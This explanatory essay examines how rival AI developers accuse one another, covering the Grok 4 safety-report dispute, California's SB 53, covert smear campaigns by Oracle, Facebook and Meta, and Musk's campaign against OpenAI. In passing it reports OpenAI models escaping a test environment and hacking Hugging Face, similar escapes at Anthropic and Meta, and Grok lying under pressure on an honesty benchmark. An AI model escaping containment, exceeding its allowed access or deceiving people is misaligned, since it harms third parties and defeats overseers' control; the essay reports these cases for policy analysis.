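# Accusations Between Rival AI Developers: Insider Leaks, Strategic Complaints and How to Screen Them

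## How an AI developer can gain from accusing a competitor

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four have made safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test, secure or limit their models. Some are voluntary, some are contractual, and a growing number are legally binding. A competitor-sourced allegation is an accusation against a developer that a rival makes, pays for, passes on or helps to produce. Such allegations are hard to handle because a rival often understands the technology better than anyone else outside the accused company, but also benefits if people believe the accusation.

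### The July 2025 criticism of xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. That same week an earlier version of its chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI published no system card with the new model, that is, no report of the safety tests it had run and their results. Two researchers at rival companies objected under their own names, as Al-Sibai recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible" and thought it "unclear if any safety training was done". Barak had hesitated to post because "I work at a competitor", but insisted that "it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks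 granted that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own with safety reports, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. "xAI does not", Marks wrote.

The critics were right that the report was missing, which anyone could check. xAI had also pledged to be open about its risk assessments, joining other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed. The charge that xAI had done no testing was much harder to judge. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, called it false and said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

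On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, the company published a safety report and a risk framework. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) identifies biology as the area of highest concern. The model scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology, where human experts average 22%. xAI had responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. Marks had wondered in July whether any tests xAI had run would call for extra safeguards, and evidently some did. But the results cover the versions on sale in August, and xAI did not state which tests it had run before 9 July or whether the filters were already working on that date. The more serious half of the accusation therefore remains unsettled. xAI did state in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for its next model, that it had run its evaluations before release.

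The framework also drew criticism. In it, xAI (2025) required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, before release. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. The blog ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the framework is supposed to address. Still, critics were now debating the contents of a public document, which is better than debating whether one exists.

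The rivals can't be credited with the change, because Musk was also under pressure from Congress, as the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, shows. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU expected signatories to comply from August 2025, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. The timing of the change fits that deadline at least as well as it fits the rivals' two posts on X.

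### What the accuser stands to gain

The most obvious gain is customers. Many businesses get AI models through a cloud provider's catalogue, which lists competing products together. Microsoft sells Grok 4 this way, and on the catalogue page, Microsoft's *Grok 4*, it warns buyers that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others it offers, with a higher risk of harmful output. Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok 4, so its warning is more credible than the same words would be from OpenAI. Such a warning tends to send business to the other models in the catalogue, whoever issues it.

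Developers also compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care how their employer behaves. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote in his parting letter about how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions", according to a CNN (2026) article that also covered the exit of two xAI co-founders within 24 hours. Nothing in the article suggests that a rival's criticism drove anyone out, but it does suggest that a company seen to break its promises could lose people its competitors would like to hire. Accusations may also affect a rival's investors, who have reason to value a company less if it faces fines, lost contracts or a forced delay, though this is mostly inference.

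The largest gain may come from regulation, and here the evidence is better. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen an AI safety law that it had lobbied against a year earlier. The month before, two of OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring of models while they are still in training. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that such rules would impose costs on smaller developers and could form a "moat" around established ones, but that the protections might still be needed. OpenAI had itself warned in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often cannot.

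OpenAI did not accuse anyone when it made that request. But a developer that wants a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself needs an example of the harm the rule would prevent, and a competitor's broken promise is a good one. A developer that wants lighter rules for itself can also use the broken promise, by arguing that regulators should focus on the company that misbehaved.

Several things discourage developers from accusing rivals. Most could be accused of something in return. Google and OpenAI have both released models before the accompanying system cards, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best performers lacked independent oversight. A scandal at one company can also bring stricter rules for all of them. Rivals sometimes work together too. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety,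 according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Economists have built formal models of accusers' incentives, but even without one, it seems likely that a developer gains most by attacking a rival over something the developer itself does well.

### Five kinds of conduct

A developer that wants to exploit a rival's failings, real or supposed, has several ways to go about it. They run roughly from the least to the most damaging when the charge is false:

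1. Its staff criticise the rival openly, as Barak and Marks did. Readers know who is speaking and can allow for it.
2. It amplifies a claim that someone else made and nobody has proved. The claim reaches a larger audience, and the company can still maintain that it accused no one.
3. It solicits leaks from the rival's insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who know non-public facts. An insider who agrees may break a contract or the law, and the company may collect trade secrets along with any evidence of a breach.
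4. It pays a proxy, a person or group that makes the claim on the company's behalf without saying so. The audience mistakes an interested party for a neutral one.
5. It files a formal complaint with a regulator or a court. The rival may then have to hand over documents and spend months on its defence, even if the complaint has no merit.

Ranking these accusers by blame would give a different order. A developer that files a well-supported complaint in its own name behaves better than one that hides behind a proxy, and its complaint may be the regulator's only way of learning about the breach.

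### Truth, motive and evidence

People who argue about these cases often fail to separate whether the claim is true, why the accuser made it, and how the accuser got the evidence. In July 2025, the claim about the missing report was true, but the claim about missing tests was unproven. The motive was mixed or at least open to suspicion, as Barak saw. The evidence was obtained legitimately, since it consisted of a public product and the absence of a public document.

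A claim made from a selfish motive can still be true, and if anything, a company with money at stake will search harder for real breaches than a disinterested observer would. Motive matters to the extent that the case depends on the accuser's word. Readers could confirm without trusting Marks that xAI had published no system card, but to believe that xAI did no testing, they had to rely on someone who worked for a competitor and had no access to xAI's records. (Hendrycks, who advised xAI, was hardly neutral either.) A developer is also unlikely to report a failing that it shares, so its silence is poor evidence that its rivals are keeping their promises.

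How an accuser got its evidence matters mainly for law and fairness, since a stolen test report can still be accurate. It also affects how far the evidence can be trusted if it gave someone a reason to select or alter the material, for example when a company paid for documents that would look bad.

### The commitments at stake

The promises that matter most here are in developers' published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the results that would worry it and the safeguards it would then add. Until recently, a company could usually ignore its own framework without breaking any law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that this also left insiders exposed, because many whistleblower laws protect only people who report something illegal.

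California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. Its stricter duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15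 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53's penalties, so a rival that wants to use the law against a competitor has to persuade that office to act. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). xAI issued a revised framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect.

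SB 53 lets a company largely decide what its framework contains, which makes the framework easier to keep but also means that a dispute can depend on how the company worded it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives or sabotages its developers. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, which in its view this model could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also acknowledged having no definitive test of that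 ability and relying on proxy measures and its own experts' judgement. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders could read the framework, and at least one lawyer at another advocacy group found it unambiguous, but they could not inspect the internal judgements on which OpenAI's answer depended.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a document, and they can test a model once it is on sale. They usually cannot see which tests the company ran before release, what the results were, how well it guards its models against theft or what it does with models it uses only internally. As Bommasani and colleagues observed, most of what the public knows about developers' practices is what the developers chose or were obliged to disclose. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. When xAI sued to block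 a separate California law on training data, it argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

SB 53 has only partly closed the gap. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI revealed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only days later. The attorney general has since opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators can subpoena internal records, but they first need a reason to do so. Some proposals would have an outside body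 routinely check commitments. For now, a developer that suspects a hidden breach at a competitor will often need someone inside that company to confirm it.

California law gives limited protection to AI company employees who report wrongdoing. SB 53 protects those who work on risk assessment or management if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing this group. An older state law protects all California employees who report a suspected violation of any statute, which now includes a breach of the company's own framework. Both laws broadly cover only reports to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act on them, so neither protects an employee who takes the same evidence to a competitor.

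## Covert campaigns against technology rivals: Oracle, Facebook and Meta

A company can try to damage a rival without help from the rival's employees by hiring detectives to look for something embarrassing and public relations firms to spread it. Oracle did both to Microsoft and its allies in 1999 and 2000. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, paid firms for similar work at least three times between 2011 and 2022. Journalists exposed all four campaigns and the companies then had to explain themselves, so there is an unusually good record of who paid for what and how accurate the claims were.

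### Oracle and Microsoft's allies, 2000

In June 1999 Microsoft was on trial for abusing its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Oracle, a database company and a bitter rival, had given documents and guidance to the Justice Department, which brought the case along with a group of states. On 2 June the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank in California, ran full-page advertisements in the New York Times and the Washington Post. They carried an open letter from 240 academics, who argued that antitrust prosecutions harm consumers. Microsoft was arguing the same thing in court, and the government's lead lawyer brought up the letter there the next day. The institute presented it as independent. Oracle saw the advertisements and hired Investigative Group International (IGI), a Washington detective agency, to look into the institute. (A law firm working for Microsoft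 later used the same agency in a software piracy case.)

Microsoft and the institute's president, David Theroux, both admitted that Microsoft had paid for the advertisements. *'Unbiased' Ads for Microsoft Came at a Price* (Brinkley, 1999) described a bill for $153,868.67 that Theroux had sent to Microsoft. It covered the advertisements and a trip to Washington for a press conference, including a first-class flight because "the airlines were heavily booked". Microsoft had given the institute $203,217 in a year, more than any other outside donor, although Theroux had maintained that it was just one of 2,000 members and paid about $10,000 a year. He had also maintained that the money for the advertisements came from the institute's general funds. Brinkley's newspaper, the New York Times, got the documents from a source it described only as a Microsoft adversary in the computer industry.

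The following May, *Bill Sends In The Troops* (Grimaldi, 2000) reported that Microsoft had given more than $750,000 over two years to groups that had attacked the antitrust case. More than $215,000 of that went to the National Taxpayers Union, which had blamed the case for $38.6 billion of losses in state pension funds.

Oracle got into trouble over its detectives' methods. CNNfn's *Microsoft trash caper widens* (2000) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that IGI had collected the National Taxpayers Union's rubbish to get at its papers. In June 2000 a woman who called herself Blanca Lopez tried to buy the rubbish of another group, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), from its office cleaners, but they turned her down. CBS News' *Oracle Hired Firm To Eye Microsoft Allies* gives the price as $1,200. The New York Times, in an article reposted as FreedomWorks' *Oracle Hired a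 Detective Agency To Investigate Microsoft’s Allies*, reported that she had got in with a key from another tenant, whose credit application bore the name of an investigator with past links to IGI. Reporters connected the offer to IGI, and on 27 June Oracle admitted that it was IGI's client. The Independent Institute and another group with Microsoft funding had also reported stolen laptops, but Simpson and Bridis, in *Oracle admits it hired agency to investigate allies of Microsoft*, wrote that nobody had substantiated the early reports of a break-in and a theft.

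Oracle did not apologise, and argued in its statement (Oracle, 2000) that the groups had misrepresented themselves as independent and that their hidden funding could have swayed a major antitrust case. It had left the methods to IGI but insisted that they be legal. The next day Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, took responsibility for authorising the investigation and its budget, as quoted in FreedomWorks' *Firm Oracle hired to investigate Microsoft tried to sift garbage*. He claimed never to have heard of IGI until that week, which reporters found very hard to believe. *Oracle CEO rips into Gates* (Kleinbard, 2000) reports that when Ellison was asked how he would feel if Microsoft went through Oracle's rubbish, he offered to send all of it to Microsoft's headquarters.

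Ellison was right about the funding. At least one of the academics, the economist Simon Hakim, said he would not have signed the letter if he had known who was paying. Oracle also claimed that Microsoft had funded the groups' work "for the express purpose of influencing public opinion", which is harder to prove. Theroux said his institute had advocated free-market policies for years before Microsoft supported it, and Stan Liebowitz, who had co-written a book for the institute that favoured Microsoft, said the payments did not matter to him. Theroux was not a reliable witness, though. In June 2000, nine months after he had admitted otherwise, The Independent Institute (2000) again said that its general funds had paid for the advertisements.

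Oracle had hidden its own role too, which weakens its defence. If it believed it was performing a public service, it could have published its findings under its own name. According to Simpson and Bridis's sources, it had also hired a public relations firm, Chlopak, Leonard, Schechter & Associates, to pass damaging information about Microsoft's allies to the press. Microsoft (2000) called Oracle's attempt to justify its behaviour even more disturbing than the behaviour itself. It also accused Oracle of hypocrisy, naming several anti-Microsoft groups that it said Oracle had funded or supported.

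Oracle suffered mainly embarrassment. A columnist for Computerworld (2000) wrote that the affair had backfired, because the press spent more time on Oracle's ethics than on Microsoft's covert activity. IGI's lead investigator on the project resigned. But the campaign-finance group Common Cause repeated the findings later that year in *The Microsoft Playbook* (2000) and credited the investigation that Oracle had paid for. In April 2004 Oracle joined ACT, the group whose rubbish the woman had tried to buy. By then, ACT's president was defending Oracle's bid for another software company against the Justice Department, according to Taft's *Oracle Puts Trashgate Behind It, Joins ACT* (2004).

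### Facebook and Burson-Marsteller, 2011

Facebook's campaign against Google had less basis in fact. Facebook hired Burson-Marsteller, one of the largest public relations firms, to interest journalists in Social Circle, a little-known Google feature that identified a user's connections from their Google contacts and public pages on other sites. Two recent recruits to the firm, the former television anchor Jim Goldman and the former political columnist John Mercurio, pitched the story without naming their client. They claimed that Social Circle violated the privacy of millions of Americans and broke federal trade rules. On 3 May 2011, Mercurio offered to ghost-write an opinion piece for Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, and to help place it in an outlet such as the Washington Post. Soghoian refused and posted the email exchange online.

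Goldman had taken the story to USA Today, which investigated and judged his pitch "largely untrue". Its report, which Consumer Watchdog reprinted as *Google Deflects PR Firm’s Attack of Gmail Privacy*, did find a smaller problem with Social Circle. Of the 26 avid Gmail users the paper asked, only two were even vaguely aware of it, and 14 said they would turn it off if they could. Google said the only way to disable it was to stop using Gmail.

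The journalist Danny Sullivan came to much the same view in Search Engine Land's *Examining Facebook's "Smear Campaign" Concerns About Google Social Circles*. He saw no sign that Google was using any information from Facebook, and said anything it might be using was already public. But he thought Google should provide an "off" button. So Facebook could fairly have complained about the lack of one, but its public relations firm pitched a bigger complaint that was mostly false.

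The client's identity stayed secret for only days before *Facebook Busted in Clumsy Smear on Google* (Lyons), published in the Daily Beast, named Facebook, which confirmed it. Facebook told Sullivan that it had not authorised or intended a smear, and had wanted third parties to verify that people had not approved of Google's use of their data. It conceded that it should have raised the issue "in a serious and transparent way". Facebook had asked Burson-Marsteller to withhold its name on the grounds that the information was public and any news outlet could check it. *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn’t have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook* (Olivarez-Giles, 2011) reproduced a statement in which the firm said that withholding the name was against its policies and that it should have declined the job.

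Facebook's reason for staying anonymous, that anyone could check the claims, is probably the best one a hidden sponsor can give. But most readers of an opinion piece check nothing, and they would have trusted this one because a former government privacy researcher had apparently written it. They would also have wanted to know that Facebook and Google were fighting over access to Facebook's data, which would have helped explain why an obscure feature, about a year and a half old, had suddenly become news. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Smear campaign has Facebook's face red* (2011) reported talk of Richard Nixon, but Facebook seems to have suffered little beyond ridicule.

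### Facebook and Definers, 2018

In 2018 Facebook was more worried about its critics than about Google. It was using Definers Public Affairs, a firm that offered companies the kind of opposition research common in politics, collecting damaging information about opponents to use against them. In January the investor and philanthropist George Soros called Facebook a "menace to society" in a speech at Davos. According to *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (Schrage, 2018), an account by Facebook's outgoing head of communications, the company asked Definers to find out whether Soros had a financial motive. When a coalition called Freedom from Facebook later began campaigning against the company, Definers also looked into who was behind it.

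That autumn, journalists received the resulting two-page document, titled "Freedom from Facebook Potential Funding". BuzzFeed News' *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* called it "largely innocuous". Gizmodo was harsher, writing that the document used cherry-picked news clippings to conflate Soros with the campaign.

The document seems to have been accurate in a narrow sense. Common Dreams' *In Thanksgiving Eve News Dump, Facebook Admits Hiring GOP Operatives* (2018) quotes Schrage as writing that Soros was funding "several of the coalition members", and Definers pointed to public statements by one of the campaign's organisers. But funding an organisation that joins a campaign is not the same as funding the campaign. In November 2018, Axios reported that the main early funder of Freedom from Facebook was David Magerman, a Pennsylvania philanthropist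 and former hedge fund executive. Definers had used a true fact to direct reporters to the wrong person. Choosing Soros made this worse because he is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories, as Fleishman noted in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network’s Opponents* (2018).

The New York Times also reported that NTK Network, a conservative news site that shared staff and offices with Definers, had published dozens of articles attacking Facebook's rivals Google and Apple. One called Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, a hypocrite for criticising Facebook over privacy when Apple also collected a lot of data. In a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *George Soros' foundation blasts "Facebook’s smear campaign"*, Facebook replied that it had never asked Definers to write or pay for articles on its behalf, or to spread misinformation.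 That could be true even if Definers ran the articles to please its client. Schrage's account is consistent with this. He listed distinguishing Facebook from its competitors among the uses of such work, and admitted that the relationship became "less centrally managed" as the engagement grew.

The New York Times exposed all this on 14 November, after more than 50 interviews (Reisinger, 2018, *The Latest Allegations Against Facebook*). Facebook disputed parts of the story but dropped Definers within about a day. Schrage, who had announced months earlier that he was leaving, took the blame for hiring the firm.

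Schrage still argued that it would be irresponsible for a company not to understand its critics' possible conflicts of interest. That is reasonable, and Ellison had said something similar in 2000, but Oracle and Facebook had very different evidence. The documents on the Independent Institute included a bill showing that Microsoft had paid for a particular advertisement, while Definers had evidence of grants to some of a coalition's members. AI companies that call their critics proxies face the same problem of proof as Facebook did.

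### Meta and Targeted Victory, 2022

By 2022 Meta was losing young users to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. That March, *Facebook paid Republican strategy firm to malign TikTok* (Lorenz and Harwell, 2022) revealed in the Washington Post that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, one of the largest Republican consulting firms, to turn the American public against TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Targeted Victory had contracts with dozens of other public relations firms for the work and helped place opinion pieces around the country, especially in key congressional districts.

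The Denver Post ran a letter from a "new parent" who was "concerned" about children's mental health and data privacy. The Des Moines Register ran another under the name of Mary McAdams, who chaired a local Democratic group. Targeted Victory's staff wrote in internal emails that her title would "carry a lot of weight with legislators and stakeholders", according to Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok*. The firm's operatives did not disclose whom they were working for. They also placed letters praising Facebook, for example for its support of Black-owned businesses, which did not mention the firm's involvement either.

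The letters raised fair questions about whether TikTok harms children and how much influence China has over it, and the people who signed them may have been sincere. But Targeted Victory also spread rumours of dangerous TikTok "challenges". In October 2021 it promoted a local news report from Hawaii about a "Slap a Teacher" challenge, though Lorenz and Harwell found that no such challenge existed on TikTok. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Sponsored Campaign Against TikTok, Washington Post* (2022) recounts that the firm also drew attention to "devious licks", a supposed craze for damaging school property. The Post reported that the alleged trends had originated on Facebook, which belongs to Meta, the company paying Targeted Victory to alarm parents about TikTok.

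Meta did not apologise this time. A spokesman told the Post that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in keeping with their growing success. The campaign brought Meta more bad press. The Associated Press (2022) opened its report by recalling the campaigns of 2011 and 2018, whose exposure had evidently not deterred the company from hiring a third firm.

### What the press caught

Coverage of these campaigns often focused more on the hidden sponsor than on the accusation, even though each campaign contained something accurate. This may be partly because a hidden sponsor is a simpler story. One email and a confirmation were enough to identify the client, whereas Sullivan had to work through the history of a Google product to judge Facebook's claims about it. Secrecy was no sign that a claim was false, since Oracle hid its role and had the best evidence of the four.

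Journalists did most of the checking because these accusations went to the press rather than to a court or regulator. The checking was effective when a pitch reached someone with the expertise and time to investigate it, such as Soghoian or the reporters at USA Today. It was much less effective in 2021 and 2022, when Targeted Victory worked through local news and letters pages. An editor at a regional paper can confirm that a letter writer exists, but is unlikely to discover that a consulting firm in another state helped arrange the letter.

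Newspapers also helped the accusers. The New York Times based its 1999 story about the Independent Institute on documents from a rival of Microsoft and kept the source's name secret. But it told readers that the source was an adversary, and it asked Theroux and Microsoft about the bill. Both confirmed the payment, so readers didn't have to rely on the source's word.

All four campaigns became known because their secrecy failed. An untraced campaign would look like ordinary news coverage or a letter from a worried parent, so these cases don't show how many others the press has missed.

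## The campaign against OpenAI's leadership and the Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk campaigned against OpenAI both openly and covertly. He sued the company in his own name and spread an unproven murder claim on X, while intermediaries, some of whom he paid, circulated damaging material about its chief executive, Sam Altman. Meanwhile, several of OpenAI's own senior staff had concluded from working with Altman that he was dishonest. Both sets of accusations circulated in Silicon Valley at the same time, and the staff's stronger accusations were harder to notice among the weaker ones from Musk's campaign.

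### From co-founder to competitor

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He launched xAI in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He later withdrew that suit, and in August he filed another in federal court. He claimed the two men had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves by doing so (in legal terms, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment). He wanted Altman removed and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. The press reported the sum as between $134 billion and $150 billion.

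Musk and OpenAI gave different accounts of why he sued. Musk told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that OpenAI's board had noticed when it fired Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days. OpenAI called the suit sour grapes. It argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company and wanted to help xAI.

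Some of the evidence favours OpenAI's account. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that his lawyers failed to object to a document during the trial, which opened the door to "potentially damaging evidence" about the bid. The trial exhibits collected by The Verge include early exchanges in which Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, worried about how much control Musk had. The blogger thezvi considers Altman a habitual liar, but in *OpenAI #16* still found Altman's version of the split with Musk more accurate than Musk's. But the exhibits also show that Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission and stressed that the organisation should be a nonprofit. He may well have both believed that Altman had betrayed a charity and wanted the company for himself.

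Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office oversees charities in the state, to join his suit. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta's office declined in April 2025 because Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's bid for OpenAI, and that Musk did not want to buy it if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

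That same month the suit gained support from twelve former OpenAI employees, who were much harder to dismiss as competitors. They asked the court to accept a brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used this structure to recruit staff. They knew about the recruiting first hand because they had been recruited themselves. The New Yorker later reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that Altman had told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers had taken large pay cuts to join. But the former employees could not establish whether Altman and Brockman had made a binding promise to Musk, which he had to prove in court.

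OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, on terms it had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit now owns about 26% of the company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

### The claims about Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in October 2024 that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. He died in his San Francisco apartment the next month, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents did not accept the ruling. When his mother, Poornima Ramarao, wrote on X that someone had murdered him, Musk replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide", according to Fortune's *San Francisco police report officially rules OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death suicide* (2025). In January 2025 Musk reposted the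 murder claim to his 213 million followers, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk* (2025).

On 14 February 2025 the authorities released a 13-page medical examiner's report confirming that Balaji's death was a suicide, according to Schweller (2025) in *San Fransisco Police Rule OpenAI Whistleblower Death a Suicide in Final Report*. They concluded that Balaji had been alone and found no sign of a struggle or forced entry. Futurism reported that Ramarao saw "tons of inconsistencies" in the decision. The family later disputed it in a lawsuit against the city, which NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* describes. In September Musk declared that Balaji "was murdered". Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*,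 pointed out that this directly contradicted the official finding.

In January, Musk could have argued that the authorities had not yet explained their conclusion. By September they had explained it, but he was more certain than before. Balaji's parents have an obvious reason to keep asking questions about their son's death. Musk, however, was suing OpenAI and selling a competing product, and most people who saw his posts probably had not read the medical examiner's report. The journalist Ronan Farrow spent months investigating this and other allegations against Altman and found nothing to corroborate them.

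### What the insiders wrote

Farrow was working with Andrew Marantz on an investigation of Altman that The New Yorker published on 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial. They interviewed more than a hundred people and drew on two collections of documents by senior OpenAI staff. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

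In 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He described the memo in sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after he told them of his concerns, and he thought they should fire Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

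Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, wrote the other collection. In one episode, which thezvi quotes from The New Yorker, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. The first item was a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project close to building human-level AI. Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the promise largely worthless. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this.

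Both men wrote these documents while they still worked at OpenAI, before they ran the competing companies that might now give them the same motive as Musk. Sutskever also had a great deal to lose, though he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports from the court papers that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman. Still, neither man was a neutral observer. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting for a board on which Altman's friends were not in the majority. He also testified that Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, conditions that Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected outright.

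The memo's sourcing was a bigger weakness than its author's motives. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check what she told him. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from OpenAI's internal safety board, but Sutskever never asked Kwon. He admitted in testimony that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and that "in hindsight" he had not known Altman's position on it either. He had not changed his opinion of Altman, but he had come to see second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

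That investigation was disappointing. The directors who left when Altman returned had insisted on an outside inquiry, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and that the public got only a press release of about 800 words. Two years later, The New Yorker's reporters did much of the checking that WilmerHale could have published.

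They found no single decisive document, but other people described similar behaviour from their own dealings with Altman. Some of these accounts concerned safety. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling future superintelligent AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2%. Jacob Hilton, one of the twelve former employees behind the 2025 brief, was among those who described how Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. OpenAI disputed parts of this account, including the researchers' belief that it was reserving the best hardware for profitable work. One OpenAI employee wrote in response to the article that alignment remained among the company's largest and best-equipped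 research programmes. Altman attributed some past problems to a tendency to please people and avoid conflict.

### What the intermediaries spread

Farrow and Marantz also received dossiers about Altman's private life. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said they came from Musk's intermediaries, "in some cases paid by Elon Musk". His statement doesn't establish how much Musk knew about their contents. Musk declined to be interviewed, but some of the intermediaries responded during fact-checking. Farrow, well known for investigating sexual misconduct by the film producer Harvey Weinstein, spent months investigating the allegations in the dossiers and found no evidence for them.

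The insiders' documents had known authors who could be questioned. They described meetings, messages and a contract that other people had seen, so those people could identify any errors. The dossiers came through people working for an interested party, and Farrow called the claims in them "vaporous" after examining the basis for them. The dossiers also had little bearing on how OpenAI tests its models or keeps its safety promises, both of which the insiders wrote about.

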